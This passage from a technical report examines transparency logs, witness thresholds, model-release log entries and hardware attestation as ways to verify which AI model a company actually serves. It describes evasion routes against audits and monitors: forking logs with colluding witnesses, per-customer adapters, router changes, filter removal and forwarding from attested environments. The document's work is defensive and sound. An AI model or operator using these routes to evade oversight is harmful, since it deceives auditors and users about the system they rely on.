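4. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, the two roots must be identical.
5. It saves the new tree head as its latest record.
6. It returns its own signature with the time.

If the consistency proof fails, the witness refuses to sign and may keep the request as possible evidence against the operator. A witness that has never signed for a log accepts the first valid tree head it receives, because it has no earlier tree head to compare it with. Its signature shows only that it has not signed another version of the log, and one may still exist.

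The witness must perform the third and fifth steps as a single operation. Suppose its record stands at 100 entries, and requests for 105 and 110 arrive together. Both are consistent with 100. If the witness saves 110 and then overwrites it with 105, it loses its record of the last five entries. The operator can then submit five different ones and get an honest witness to sign a fork.

Users' software contains the public keys of the chosen witnesses and a rule, such as "two of these three must sign". The log operator collects the signatures and sends them with the inclusion proof, so the software can check both without contacting anyone. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda (2025) added witnesses to a small log of encryption keys using a few dozen lines of code and adding less than a second of delay. The software rejects a tree head that lacks enough signatures before anyone relies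 on it, whereas gossip can expose a fork after somebody has relied on it.

### How many signatures are enough

Let n be the number of witnesses, k the number of signatures that users require, and f the number of dishonest witnesses. The derivation assumes only that an honest witness never signs two inconsistent tree heads. A witness with the bug described above or a stolen key therefore counts as dishonest.

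To split the log, the operator needs k signatures on each of two inconsistent tree heads, or 2k in all. Each of the n − f honest witnesses will sign at most one of the two tree heads. Each dishonest witness may sign both. The operator can therefore collect at most

```
(n - f) + 2f = n + f
```

signatures. A fork is impossible whenever 2k > n + f.

With ten witnesses and seven required signatures, an operator needs 14 signatures to get two conflicting versions of the log accepted. Honest witnesses sign only one version, but dishonest witnesses may sign both. With three dishonest witnesses, the operator can get at most 13 signatures. With four, the operator can get exactly 14 by showing one version to three of the honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining three. Each version then has three honest signatures and four dishonest ones.

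A higher threshold makes forks harder but lets fewer absent witnesses bring the log to a halt, because users' software rejects new tree heads that lack enough signatures. For ten witnesses, the numbers are:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a fork | Absent witnesses that halt the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

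Valsorda mentions requiring signatures from three of ten witnesses as a possible rule. If users and monitors both applied it, an operator could show three different logs to three separate groups of honest witnesses. His own log requires two of three, so a single dishonest witness is enough to create a fork. One of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, the company that also runs the log. Geomys could show one version to Google's witness and another to the witness of Mullvad, a VPN company, and sign both with its own witness. Valsorda writes that users are safe unless "a quorum of witnesses" colludes with the log, but under this rule a quorum is two and a fork needs only one colluding witness. The log is a demonstration, so this matters little in practice, but a serious log should not count its operator's own witness towards the threshold.

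A low threshold for users can still be safe if monitors require more signatures. Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them dishonest, and users require k signatures while monitors require m. A user's set of signatures and a monitor's set must share an honest witness if k + m > n + f. With ten witnesses, one of them dishonest, and a threshold of three for users, monitors would need nine signatures.

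The same overlap helps against an operator who merely hides the newest entries from monitors. If the user sees 101 entries and the monitor sees only the first 100, their tree heads are consistent, but the monitor misses the entry that matters. An honest witness that has signed for 101 entries won't later sign for 100, so the operator can't satisfy a monitor who insists on recent signatures. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* acknowledges that monitors may need more signatures than users, but leaves open how they should get them.

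### Certificate logs that failed

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a DigiCert certificate log. The monitor had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed their root, which differed from the root DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. He computed the correct hash of that entry and tried flipping each bit of the hash in turn. Flipping the lowest bit of the first byte gave the hash in the tree.

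A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed the bit before DigiCert signed the tree head. An operator who had replaced the certificate would have produced an entirely different hash, so the single wrong bit is good evidence of an accident. DigiCert could not repair the log, because it could not find a certificate to match the wrong hash and a corrected tree head would have contradicted the one it had already published. It stopped adding entries, and browsers prepared to drop the log. Ayer counts seven earlier log failures and reports that none affected web users.

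Witnesses would probably have missed the fault. The wrong hash was already in the tree when DigiCert signed it, so every later consistency proof would have been valid. Ayer's monitor found the fault because it recomputed the hashes from the entries.

Other logs have failed in different ways. In March 2022 Let's Encrypt compared suspicious entries in one of its logs with Google's copy and found 370 corrupted ones. It recovered the correct data for all of them from that copy, according to *Oak 2022* (2022). Later that year two more of DigiCert's Yeti logs suffered database failures that the company could not reverse, and Chrome retired them (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*). IPng Networks, a small log operator, lists one of its 2026 logs as retired because of a software bug.

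None of these failures appears to have been an attempt to deceive. Browsers can retire a broken log because website owners can get new certificates. The operator of a long-lived log of AI releases would want to keep complete copies elsewhere and publish a procedure for moving to a new log.

### Witnesses in 2025 and 2026

Several organisations now run witnesses that any suitable log can use. The Witness Network, a volunteer project, maintains a public list of logs that participating witnesses load automatically. When Valsorda added his log in late 2025, "a handful of witnesses" picked it up. Capacity is unlikely to be a problem, since IPng has tested one witness with 50,000 logs.

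But most of these witnesses are not ready for serious use. Google's TrustFabric team, which builds software for transparency logs, offers one witness for development and another for staging, the last stage before full service. It is still preparing its production witness, according to Transparency.dev. IPng has testing and staging witnesses, but no launch date for a production one. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs".

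Sigsum, a free software project for transparency logs, has published a witness policy for production use. It names witnesses from three Swedish companies, Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. All three have the same parent company, and Rudberg (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *Named policies for Sigsum*.

Google's TrustFabric team also placed 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses with trusted custodians around the world. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* treats TrustFabric as the sole "reputational unit" behind them. Spreading the devices out makes it harder to seize or coerce them all, but they should count as one witness in the threshold calculation because they all run TrustFabric's software, and the team could make them all misbehave.

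Four organisations control the operators named here: Google, IPng, Geomys and the Swedish group. A rule requiring three of the four to sign would still work if one were dishonest. WhatsApp relies on only one outside company, Cloudflare, to countersign each new version of its directory of encryption keys, as Meunier and Galicer describe in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. One honest witness is enough to prevent a split view, but the protection then depends entirely on that company and the safety of its key. Merkle Tree Certificates may increase the number of witnesses, because Apple's rules for them call for three cosignatures, though the organisations that provide those may not want to sign for other kinds of log.

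### Who could witness a log of AI models

A witness for a model log does not need to know anything about AI, and it never handles the weights. Witnesses could be rival developers, universities, national libraries, government AI institutes or the organisations that already run certificate logs. Rivals have a motive to expose each other, but they may also share investors or rent servers from the same cloud company. A government institute may have to obey the government that wants a special version of the model.

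When seven of ten witnesses must sign, no single company or government should be able to control more than three of them. This limit applies to parent companies and to governments that could compel a witness to sign. It is harder to meet than it looks because Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and DigiCert are all American. If a secret order could force them to sign a false tree head, those four would be enough for a fork.

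One remedy is to set a threshold for each kind of witness. With nine witnesses in three groups (three rival developers, three public institutes from different countries, and three universities or libraries), users' software could require two signatures from every group. A fork would then need at least one dishonest witness in each group, so the three developers could not fork the log by themselves. They could if the software instead accepted any six of the nine signatures. The drawback of group thresholds is that two absent witnesses in the same group would halt the log, whereas the simpler rule would tolerate the absence of any three. Valsorda's software already supports nested rules of this kind.

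The witnesses should also run different software. IPng uses OmniWitness, a program from Google's team, and Google's witnesses run a version of it. A bug in shared code, like the one with overlapping requests, could make several honest organisations sign a fork on the same day.

Somebody also has to decide which witnesses count. Sigsum includes its rules in its verification tools and promises never to change a rule after publishing it under a given name. If the AI company's own app contained the list of witnesses, an update could give one customer a different list, and the company could then create a split view without corrupting any witness. The list should therefore come from someone else, such as the maker of the browser or operating system.

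## What a log entry for an AI model must identify

Binary transparency uses the same kind of log for software releases. Each entry contains the hash of a released binary (a program in the form that a computer runs) instead of a certificate. Google has such a log for the system software of its Pixel phones, starting with the Pixel 6, and for its production Android apps released after 1 May 2026. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". An engineer can sign an internal test build, and a thief can sign malware with a stolen key, but neither file will be in the log unless somebody also adds a public entry for it. Google therefore tells users that if one of these newer apps has its signature but no log entry, the company did not intend to release it.

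A similar rule for AI models would help against an insider who serves an unapproved checkpoint. But an Android user can hash an app herself because the file is on her phone, while the user of a closed model has no file to hash, and the answers she gets depend on much more than the weights. The designers of a log for models have to decide exactly what claim each entry records and who could find out that it is false.

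### Claims in three software logs

The *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's log software Trillian, defines four roles for analysing such claims. The claimant makes a claim. The believer acts on it, and would not do so if the claim were false. The verifier can check whether the claim is true and reports false claims to the arbiter, who can do something about them. For website certificates, the claimant is the certificate authority, the believer is the browser and the verifier is the domain owner. The browser's maker is the arbiter, because it can stop trusting the authority.

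The claimant model also requires that the claimant sign a statement, that anyone be able to work out the claim from that statement alone, and that the claim be falsifiable. "Version 4.1 has hash A and no other" is falsifiable because a second hash for version 4.1 would refute it. "Version 4.1 is safe" is much harder to refute because people disagree about what would count against it.

An entry in the log for the Go programming language supports only a very narrow claim. Go programmers build on modules, which are packages of other people's code. Before the log existed, the go command, the tool that fetches modules, accepted whatever it received the first time and saved the hash to detect later changes. In *Proposal*, Cox and Valsorda (2019) designed the log, a public database of hashes, to protect the first download too. They defined a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads",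 so an entry is not evidence that the author is trustworthy or the code is good. Even the author cannot change a version after its release. If the database has no record for a public module, the go command stops with an error, because otherwise an attacker could block access to the database and supply any code.

Anyone can test this claim by searching the log for two records for the same version. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* does this and publishes any duplicates it finds. By 15 February 2026, it had verified a log of 50,138,204 entries.

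Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* describes a log in which each entry is a claim that a particular file is an official factory image for a particular phone. An entry has two values, a readable name for the build and a digest that covers the system software. To check a phone, its owner connects it to a computer, reads both values and runs a tool that prints OK if they are in the log, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* describes a related log for parts of Android that update separately. Its entries have four fields (the hash, the kind of hash, the package name and the version number), and anyone with a copy of the file can check that the fields match it.

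Only Google can say whether it meant to release the file. Google TrustFabric's *claimant model tutorial* similarly splits the claim of an imaginary phone maker. The maker's security team checks that it recognises the hash and that no version number appears twice, and an outside security company looks for malware.

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, logs signatures. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* points out that in Sigstore the owner of the signing identity is both claimant and verifier, because only she knows which signatures she meant to make.

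| Log | Claim | Believer | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | This is the only hash for this version of the module | The go command | Anyone who reads the log |
| Pixel firmware log | This is Google's official image for this phone | The phone's owner | Anyone with the image, for the hash; Google, for its approval |
| Sigstore | The owner of this identity signed something with this hash | Whoever downloads the file | The owner of the identity |

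None of the three has an independent arbiter comparable to a browser maker. Google runs the Go database and also develops the go command, so it would have to act against itself. The signature-logging project Sigsum says that a comparable system has no official arbiter and that a false claim would damage the publisher's reputation.

### Signed models in Sigstore's log

Developers can already sign AI models with Sigstore. In April 2025 a group including Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA released the first stable version of a tool for this, under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The developer proves her identity, for example with a Google account, and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The tool signs a list of the model's files and their hashes, and Sigstore's log, Rekor, stores the signature and certificate. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the purpose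 is to prevent a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) argues for this system. It focuses mainly on models downloaded from sites such as Hugging Face. Researchers had found 1,681 leaked access tokens for that site, any of which might have let a stranger upload a model in somebody else's name. Hugging Face lets users sign their uploads, but fewer than 2% of its models used this option.

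Even very large models can be hashed and logged in a practical amount of time. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 32 minutes to hash the 2.3 terabytes of files in the repository for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time. Signing and logging the result added less than a second.

The signed list can cover configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads) as well as the weights, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). However, the list does not seem to reach the log. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool puts the list in a standard signed envelope called DSSE. For DSSE envelopes, the log keeps only two hashes (one of the contents and one of the whole envelope), the signatures, and the keys or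 certificates needed to check them, according to Rekor's *DSSE Type Data Documentation* (2024). The log also indexes the hashes of the signed files, so someone who has a file can search for signatures on it.

A stranger who reads such an entry can tell that a certain identity signed something at a certain time, but not which product or version it was. In June 2025 the signed list also had no standard field for the model's version, which Maruseac and colleagues mention among the details they hoped to add.

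*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design from Intel Labs, proposes a log that would store known-good hashes of datasets, models and the software that processes them, along with a signed record of each step that changes a model, such as a round of training. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its data. The prototype adds these records to Rekor. When the team tested it on two small language models, it slowed training by less than 8%.

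A user, a regulator or the model's vendor can check an *Atlas* history against a list of what they expected. To trust the records themselves, they have to rely on protected hardware at the company that trains or runs the model. Spoczynski and colleagues also assume that the log's operator is honest, so their design does not deal with an operator who shows two versions of the log.

### Google's claim about split views

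When it released the signing tool, Google wrote on its security blog that public logging "ensures that split-view attacks are not possible" and that any user would therefore get exactly the same model. Logging makes such attacks riskier, but the claim is too strong. It would need at least three conditions:

1. Users' software must demand proof that the signature is in the log. OpenSSF's format also accepts ordinary keys and private certificates, so a model can have a valid signature that nobody logged. The go command's refusal to continue without a record is the stricter rule.
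2. Somebody must compare different users' views of the log, or witnesses must sign its tree heads. Otherwise the operator can fork it.
3. Somebody must look for a second entry under the same name and version, and users must have a way to hear about it.

The third condition matters most when the company itself is the attacker, because witnesses accept a second hash for the same release. If the company signs checkpoint A as version 4.1 for an auditor and checkpoint B as version 4.1 for a ministry, and logs both signatures, both recipients get valid proofs. The ministry's software won't detect the other signature, because it verifies only the evidence that came with its own copy. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that this verification takes about six milliseconds and needs no internet connection.

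A more careful version of the claim is that logging protects users from tampered models if publishers also watch the log for signatures they did not intend. This would expose a thief who used the company's identity, but if the company's own leaders sign two versions of the same model, they know about both signatures and have no reason to report themselves. An outside monitor would see two entries from the same company with unfamiliar hashes, which could just as well be two unrelated products.

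A log of model releases should therefore put the product name and version in the entry itself, where anyone can read them. Monitors could then search for duplicates as Source Spotter does for Go, and a company that wanted to serve B would have to give it a name of its own.

### Changes that a weight hash misses

Suppose an auditor has approved version 4.1 of a model, and its log entry contains a single hash, of the weights. Even if the entry is readable, it could leave out most of what the auditor needs to know. People talk to a served system, which includes the weights, adapters, system prompt, filters, routing and inference code, all of which shape its answers. A company can change any of the other parts without touching the weights file.

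The entry also needs a hash of the system prompt, because an edit to the prompt, like the one xAI reported for Grok, leaves the weight hash unchanged. For example, a company could use a prompt during the audit that tells the model to refuse questions about making nerve agents, then delete that instruction afterward.

*A fine-tuned adapter.* An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original file. In the common low-rank type, the server takes a table of weights W from the model and computes with

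```
W' = W + BA
```

where B and A are two much thinner tables that the company has trained. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the adapter needs only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A server can keep one copy of W in memory and apply different adapters for different customers. This is a cheap way to offer specialised models, and it would be just as cheap a way to give one ministry a disloyal one. A check of the original file would find the audited hash every time.

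Companies often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits to save memory. This may change every byte of the file, so the copy's hash won't match the original's even though the model gives nearly the same answers. The copy therefore needs its own hash and a reference to the original. An auditor should also test the copy, because a model can behave well at full precision and badly after rounding. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which attackers succeeded 88.7% of the time in planting harmful behaviour in quantised models that passed standard security checks.

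A router is a program that decides which model answers each message. The log might have correct entries for a large, cautious model and a small, careless one, and an auditor might have tested both. If the company then changes the routing rule to send medical questions to the small model, all the weight hashes will still match. The rule could also depend on the user's account, so a company could practise selective serving using only approved checkpoints. The entry should therefore identify the routing program and every model it can choose.

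Many services have a second, smaller model that reads questions or answers and blocks dangerous ones. An auditor who found that a chatbot refused to help with a cyberattack may have been testing this filter instead of the main model. The company can loosen the filter, or switch it off for certain customers, without changing the main model.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two Anthropic products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If "the same underlying model" means identical weights, a log of weight hashes would have one hash for both.

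Fable and Mythos have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic has announced this difference, so nobody is deceived. But a user who chose Fable and somehow reached Mythos would be using a product with different risks, and could not detect the switch from the weight hash. An audit of Fable's safeguards would not apply to Mythos either. The two need separate entries with the same weight hash and different hashes for whatever implements the safeguards.

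### A draft for the whole model lifecycle

Sharif's proposal calls for more than a hash of the weights. It is an individual Internet-Draft, submitted to the IETF by one person from a company called CyberSecAI. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it is not a standard. Its "Standards Track" label shows only what the author hopes it will become. The version of 31 March 2026 was set to expire on 2 October.

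The draft describes a chain of signed records. The first covers the training data, the second the weights, an optional third a quantised copy, and the fourth a deployment on particular servers. The deployment record contains the weight hash, a field for a hardware report on what the machine loaded, and a public key. The server uses the matching secret key to sign every answer together with hashes of the question and the weights. A customer who kept a harmful answer could later show which deployment signed it.

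This would be useful in a dispute. The design also covers quantised copies in more detail than any other discussed here. For each layer of the model, the record gives the hashes before and after rounding and the size of the rounding errors. Unusually large errors may be a sign of tampering, but checking for them is not a reliable test, because an attacker could prepare the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out the bad behaviour.

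The draft has two larger gaps. None of its records has a field for the system prompt, adapters, filters or router, so a company could change any of these without invalidating any signature. The draft also uses Merkle trees for training documents and layers of weights, but has no public log of releases. Because there is no such log and customers get the signing keys from the company's own website, the company could show different keys and deployment records to different people.

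Sharif acknowledges that anyone who obtains the company's root key could forge the whole chain, and recommends protected hardware and several keyholders. Those measures help against thieves but do little against leaders who control the hardware and appoint the keyholders. Old keys also leave the public list after a recommended 30 days and remain only in the company's archive. An investigator checking an answer a year later would need the company's help unless somebody had saved the key. A public log of keys and deployments would deal with much of this.

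### A sample entry

The following entry is an illustration, not an existing format. The company is fictional, and the hashes are shortened.

```
product:           Example Chat
version:           4.1.3
in service from:   2027-01-11 09:00 UTC, replacing 4.1.2
weights:           3fa9...  (SHA-256, 1 GB chunks)
  rounded from:    77c1...
configuration:
  adapters:        none
  system prompt:   c27e...
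  filters:         81d0...
  router:          none
  inference code:  5b46...
audit:             e90c...  (hash of the auditor's signed report)
signer:            Example AI, release key 7
```

The claim is that from 09:00 on 11 January, everyone who selects Example Chat gets this system and no other until a later entry replaces it. The words "and no other" rule out serving some users a different system. The replacement rule deals with rollback, because version 4.1.2 is no longer the correct version to serve once this entry takes effect, even though its own entry remains in the log.

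Monitors use the product name and version to find duplicate entries, so the company must not reuse the same combination. The entry must also include the hash of the weights and the method used to compute it. Meiklejohn and colleagues speed up their tool by cutting large files into chunks, hashing each chunk, and then hashing the list of results. Two people who use different chunk sizes would get different hashes for the same file and might wrongly suspect that someone had swapped the weights.

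If a model has no adapters, its entry should list "none" for them under configuration, because otherwise the company could add one later without contradicting anything it had signed. The entry also includes the inference code, which assembles the other parts and controls settings such as how much randomness goes into an answer.

The audit reference should lead to a report signed by the auditor that includes the hashes of the weights and configuration. Otherwise the company could cite a genuine report on a different version. An auditor who only sent questions to a server could not have computed those hashes, so she should state in her report that the company supplied them. Hashes supplied by the company are much weaker evidence that she audited the version in the log.

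The company reports the start time itself, but the log's tree heads and the witnesses' signatures show roughly when the entry appeared. A company that backdated an entry to cover an unannounced change would have to explain why tree heads from the days in between do not include it.

The entry makes a compound claim, and different people would have to check its parts:

| Part of the claim | Who could show that it is false |
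|---|---|
| No other entry has this name and version | Anyone who reads the log |
| The company approved this release | The company |
| The auditor tested this combination | The auditor |
| The entry was in the log before the start time | Anyone with the tree heads from that period |
| The servers run these weights and this configuration | Someone with trustworthy evidence from the servers |

The last row is the hardest to verify, because even an auditor with a copy of the weights does not know what the servers loaded. One possible source of evidence is attestation, a report signed by the server's hardware. Without attestation, the entry is still a precise public promise that a whistleblower or a court could later use as evidence against the company.

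### How often an entry should change

If log entries contained only a hash of the model's weights, the company might need to make a new one only every few months. Each entry would record a significant change, and an auditor could keep up with them. But the company could then rewrite the system prompt or remove the filter without making an entry.

If each entry covers everything, the log needs too many entries. A system prompt that includes today's date, for example, has a new hash every day. Companies also test small variations on some of their users, and three simultaneous tests with two options each produce eight different systems. If a company starts a new set of tests every day, that makes 2,920 entries a year. The log could easily store them, but an auditor who needs weeks for each version couldn't keep up. Monitors would also soon stop paying attention to changes, and could miss a malicious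 change among thousands of trivial ones.

One way to reduce the number of entries is to log a template for the prompt, with a marked slot for the date. Each slot then needs rules for what it can contain. A slot for a date is harmless if the inference code accepts only dates, but a slot for "account-specific instructions" could contain the password to a backdoor for one customer's account. The entry should cover anything the company adds on the user's behalf, but not her own messages and saved preferences, because she supplies those herself.

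A log could also use two kinds of entry. A release entry would cover the parts that change slowly, such as the weights, adapters and inference code, and would refer to a full audit. Shorter configuration entries would refer back to the release entry and record each new prompt, filter or routing rule. If the company published the text of its prompts, anyone could quickly compare two versions. A company that wants to keep a prompt secret could log a salted hash of it, which hides the text until the company chooses to reveal it.

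Letting the company change filters without a new audit as long as they only become stricter would be difficult, because "stricter" is hard to define. A filter that blocks more questions about explosives may also block a chemistry teacher's questions, and a retrained filter will usually become stricter on some questions and looser on others. A better rule might be to log every change immediately and let the auditor test a sample of them, with full tests for any change that affects dangerous subjects.

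Different users can apply different standards. Trillian's documentation distinguishes believers who "trust but verify", acting on a claim before anyone has checked it, from those who verify before use. An ordinary chatbot app could accept any configuration as soon as it is in the log, while a defence ministry could insist on one that an auditor has confirmed. The ministry would then get fixes later. If someone discovers a way around the filter on a Friday night, the company can log and install a fix within minutes, but the ministry will still be using the old, audited filter on Monday, after the flaw has become public knowledge.

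## Tying the logged hash to the running model with trusted hardware

Even with a complete log entry for Example Chat, Example AI could publish the hash of checkpoint A but run checkpoint B. An auditor who visited the data centre and hashed the files on a server could not rule this out, because the company could load different files after she left, and she would not know which of its thousands of machines answered a particular question. Some processors can do a similar check whenever a machine starts, and sign the result with a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to access.

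### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the main operating system, and from the machine's administrators. AI services often run a whole virtual computer, with its own operating system, inside the environment. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and recent GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100 can join the protected area. The virtual computer typically verifies the GPU before letting it in, as Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*.

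While the environment starts, the processor hashes the software and settings it loads to produce a hash called the measurement. An attestation is a report that contains the measurement and a signature from a key inside the chip. The chip's maker certifies that key, so anyone can check the report much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

Whoever requests the report also supplies a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip includes it in what it signs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that this prevents replay. Without a nonce, the company could save a report that matched the logged hash and present it later, when the machine was running something else.

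### One question to Example Chat

Imagine that Example AI runs its service in such environments and adds the expected measurement to each log entry. A customer types a question into an app that she trusts:

1. The app sends the server a nonce and asks for an attestation.
2. The server's trusted execution environment created a pair of keys when it started, and the secret key never leaves it. The chip signs a report with the measurement, the nonce and the public key.
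3. The app checks the chip's signature against the maker's certificates.
4. The app looks up the current log entry for Example Chat, verifies the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures, and compares the two measurements.
5. If they match, the app encrypts the question with the public key from the report. If not, it sends nothing.
6. The server decrypts the question inside the environment, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

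The encryption in step 5 connects the answer to the report. Without it, the company could get a valid report from a machine running the logged model and then pass the question to a different one. Only the attested environment has the secret key, so no other machine can read the question unless the program inside the environment forwards it. Step 4 uses the current entry to prevent rollback.

The company could exploit that exception for forwarding by writing a program that decrypts the question inside the environment, sends it to another model on an ordinary server and returns that model's answer. All six steps would still succeed. Shiina and colleagues point out that running software in a protected virtual machine does not restrict its network connections, so someone has to examine what the program does as well as check its measurement.

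Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with two programs that process photographs. They entered both programs' measurements in a small log and set up a client to accept any program with a valid attestation and a log entry. The client accepted both programs, which returned identical images for all 27 test photographs. But one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data from which Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly. They ran the test in ordinary software with a simulated hardware key, and they do not suggest that Apple, whose photo service prompted the work, secretly keeps such data. The outcome was more or less guaranteed once they had authorised both programs, but it usefully illustrates that attestation identifies a program and a person still has to find out how that program behaves.

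### Weights that load after start-up

The measurement can also miss the weights. It covers what the machine loads as it starts, but the inference program usually reads the weights from a disk later, once the operating system is running. The attestation would then be the same for checkpoint A and checkpoint B. In *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's plans for private AI servers, the security firm Trail of Bits mentions that it had already built an attack that swaps a model's weights as the model loads.

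Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in trusted execution environments, has a tool for this problem called Modelwrap, described in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026). The idea is to measure, at start-up, both the expected hash of the weights and the code that will enforce it.

Modelwrap first packs the weights into a read-only disk image and divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks. It hashes every block and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree like the ones in transparency logs, except that each node combines 128 hashes instead of two. A 554-gigabyte model has about 135 million blocks, and four levels of nodes are enough to connect them to one root.

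Tinfoil then puts the root into the kernel command line, a string of settings that the operating system's core reads at startup. The processor includes this string in the measurement, so the attestation depends on the root and, through it, on every weight, even though no weights have loaded yet.

dm-verity, a part of Linux, enforces this by checking every read from the disk. When the inference program requests a block, dm-verity hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root, and returns the data only if the result matches the expected root hash. If even one bit has changed, the program gets an error instead. The inference program needs no modification. Tinfoil says that Android phones have protected their system software this way since 2013.

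Tinfoil's own figures suggest that the cost is modest:

| Model | Size | Time to package |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

The hash tree takes up about 0.8% extra storage, mostly for one 32-byte hash per 4,096-byte block. Loading a model from a fast disk with nothing already in memory takes about 80% longer, so a server that used to need five minutes would need nine. This delay normally happens once, when the server starts. After the weights are in the GPU's memory, the model answers at full speed because dm-verity no longer has to check them.

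For a model with public weights, anyone can download the files, run Modelwrap and compare the root with the one in the attestation. For a closed model, only the developer and an auditor with a copy of the weights can do this. Other people can still check whether the root has changed, which is enough to reveal a swap after review. The root covers the whole disk image, so it will differ from an ordinary hash of the same weights. A log entry should list both hashes, and the auditor should compute both from the files she tested.

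Modelwrap controls which bytes leave the disk but not what the program does with them. If the measured program accepts adapters over the network, the company can change the model without altering the disk. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes solving part of this problem by hashing the base model and its adapter together at start-up and reusing that hash in every later attestation. A further attestation binds the hash, the user's input and the system prompt to each answer. Filters and routers would need similar treatment.

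The same hardware can free an auditor from relying on a hash supplied by the company. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the audit runs inside a trusted execution environment, which hashes the model, runs the auditor's code and test questions, and publishes an attestation linking the hash to the result. When the provider later loads a model to serve users, the environment compares its hash with the audited one and stops if they differ. A user can then get an attestation that links the model, the audit result, her question and the answer. The environment can also round a model's weights and certify which original the rounded copy came from. Because the design produces a single overall result from automated tests, it is poorly suited to audits in which human experts spend weeks looking for unexpected behaviour.

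### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a service that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that a Mac could proofread a text by itself but sent emails to the service for summaries. Apple built the service mainly to keep these requests private, even from its own staff, rather than to prevent model substitution. But it already combines attestation with a public log and makes users' devices check both.

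In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish an append-only log of the measurements of all server code. A user's device encrypts each request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log, so a server running unlogged software cannot read the request. The device therefore enforces logging much as Chrome does for certificates. The original servers use Apple's own chips and run only code that Apple has signed, and administrators have no remote shell for inspecting a server or changing its software.

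Apple publishes the software images within 90 days of logging them or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Outsiders can learn of a new release immediately but may have to wait three months to inspect it. By comparison, the false Google certificate from DigiNotar became public after seven weeks. Faster publication would help, particularly if the attacker needs the altered software only briefly.

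Apple gives researchers fairly good tools for inspecting releases. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes software that lets them verify the log's consistency, download a release and run it on a Mac. Apple also offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on the servers and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks.

However, Apple has released only part of the source code, and its builds are not reproducible, meaning that outsiders can't compile the source and get a program with the same hash as the official one. So researchers have to study the finished programs, which are much harder to read. Dittmar and colleagues also found that the running service still accepted one of its access tokens after they blanked out the signature, although the published source contains a check for that signature. The check seems to have been switched off.

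A device also needs to use the same log as the researchers, or a split view could hide from them a release meant for only a few people. Users can look up their devices' transparency records and could compare them with the public list. For logs of data disclosures, Shiina and colleagues instead propose running the log in its own trusted execution environment. The log creates its signing key there, and the AI service reports which log key it uses, so a user can confirm that they both use the same log. This would remove the need for witnesses, but users would have to trust the hardware instead.

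Apple's announcements don't make clear whether the log covers the weights of the models in service. Apple promises measurements of "all code", and the images for researchers include the operating system, applications and other executables. Apple says model files have the same integrity protection as code, which should prevent tampering on the server, but this protection alone doesn't give outsiders a hash to compare with an audit. The research tools run what Apple calls "demonstration models", so researchers who boot a release cannot assume they have the production weights.

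Apple revised its security guide for the service on 7 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which reproduces the new contents list. The list includes a chapter on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour while it runs. If those assets include weights, a start-up measurement would need a mechanism like Modelwrap's to cover them.

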